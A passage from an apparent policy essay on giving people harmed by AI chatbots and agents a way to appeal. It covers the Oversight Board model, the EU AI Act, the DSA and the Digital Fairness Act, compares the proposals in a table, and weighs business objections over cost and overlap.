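AI companies could create appeals now, modeled on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its content decisions. Meta has committed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. Two board members, Carozza and Nossel (2025), argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that chatbot users should be able to object to false, defamatory or harmful output, receive a reply, and reach a human in cases of severe harm.

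Carozza and Nossel draw on two decades of social media, during which companies learned from public scandals that they needed detailed rules and outside expertise. They want AI companies to learn this sooner. They point out that Meta AI's use policy ran to just over three pages, compared with roughly 80 for the company's social media standards. Such a short policy would affect any appeal, because a reviewer can't easily test a decision against a rule with so little detail.

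Their argument concerns what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does with a payment system, but it also applies to some of the people agents harm. They cite a solar contractor in Minnesota that sued over false AI-generated reports linking it to deceptive sales practices. Like the man on the register, the contractor needed a correction of false information that an AI system had produced. Both authors are members of the Oversight Board, so they have an interest in its reputation.

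A voluntary scheme can start quickly and operate in countries without suitable laws. But the company chooses what the scheme covers and can end it. Carozza and Nossel recall that Elon Musk announced a diverse moderation council when he bought Twitter and dissolved the company's existing council two months later.

AI companies also don't operate most of the agents that refuse refunds or reject applicants, so they may have the most influence through their contracts with the businesses that do. An AI company could require every business that uses its agent to offer a complaints address, keep the action trace and answer complaints within 14 days. It could suspend businesses that repeatedly fail to do so, although that would mean punishing its own paying customers.

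The AI Act encourages voluntary codes meant to extend its requirements for high-risk systems to other AI systems. Operators and civil society groups can help write the codes, which could spread good logging and human oversight. But the high-risk requirements do not include an appeal for the person affected, so a useful code for agents would have to add one.

### Which proposals concern agents

Much of the support for an extension comes from arguments about AI in general.

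| Proposal | Main subject | Does it address agents' actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reading of the DSA | ChatGPT's hosting and platform functions | Only where the provider restricts a user |
| DSA evaluation | Online intermediaries | Not specifically |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Decisions based on high-risk AI | Only if the agent is a listed system |
| Digital Fairness Act | Consumer protection | Yes, for agents that buy on a consumer's behalf |
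| Carozza and Nossel | Chatbots' output | No |
| *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* | AI as a form of power over people | Not specifically |
| Shi and DiFranzo | People affected by agents | Yes, including notice, contestation and correction |

The general arguments still apply, because a wrongly accused customer needs a remedy whatever kind of software accused her. But they do not cover problems that matter most with agents, such as finding the operator, stopping an irreversible action and working out which of several steps went wrong.

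### Cost, overlap and faith in procedure

Businesses already object to the cost of the Digital Fairness Act. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that three retail associations want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, and to spare compliant businesses unnecessary burdens. A narrow right to review can meet these demands, because the customer already has a legal claim to her refund but lacks an affordable way to enforce it.

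SMEunited, which represents small businesses, complains in another statement carried by EUbusiness that new, overlapping requirements create legal uncertainty and compliance costs. The concern is fair, since one account closure could lead to a GDPR request, a consumer complaint and, on a marketplace, a DSA appeal. Lawmakers should let a company satisfy all of them with one notice and one review. Article 86 already limits duplication by applying only where no other EU law provides the same right.

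Supporters of redress reply that people need a way to correct the mistakes that preventive rules miss. Critics doubt that more procedure will achieve this. They object that most mistakes go unappealed, and they can also point to the settlement bodies' many default decisions, in which nobody examined the evidence.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* supports appeals but warns that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". A company can offer reasons, professional reviewers and a court-like board without any public mandate to write the rules.

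This objection has less force against the retailer, because elected lawmakers wrote the consumer law that entitles the customer to a refund, and a reviewer can hold the retailer to it. It is much stronger against an AI company that closes an account under a usage policy it wrote itself, because even a fair appeal would confirm only that the user broke the company's rule. To challenge the rule, users need a say in how the company or lawmakers write it, and reviewers need the power to recommend changing it when the same complaint recurs.
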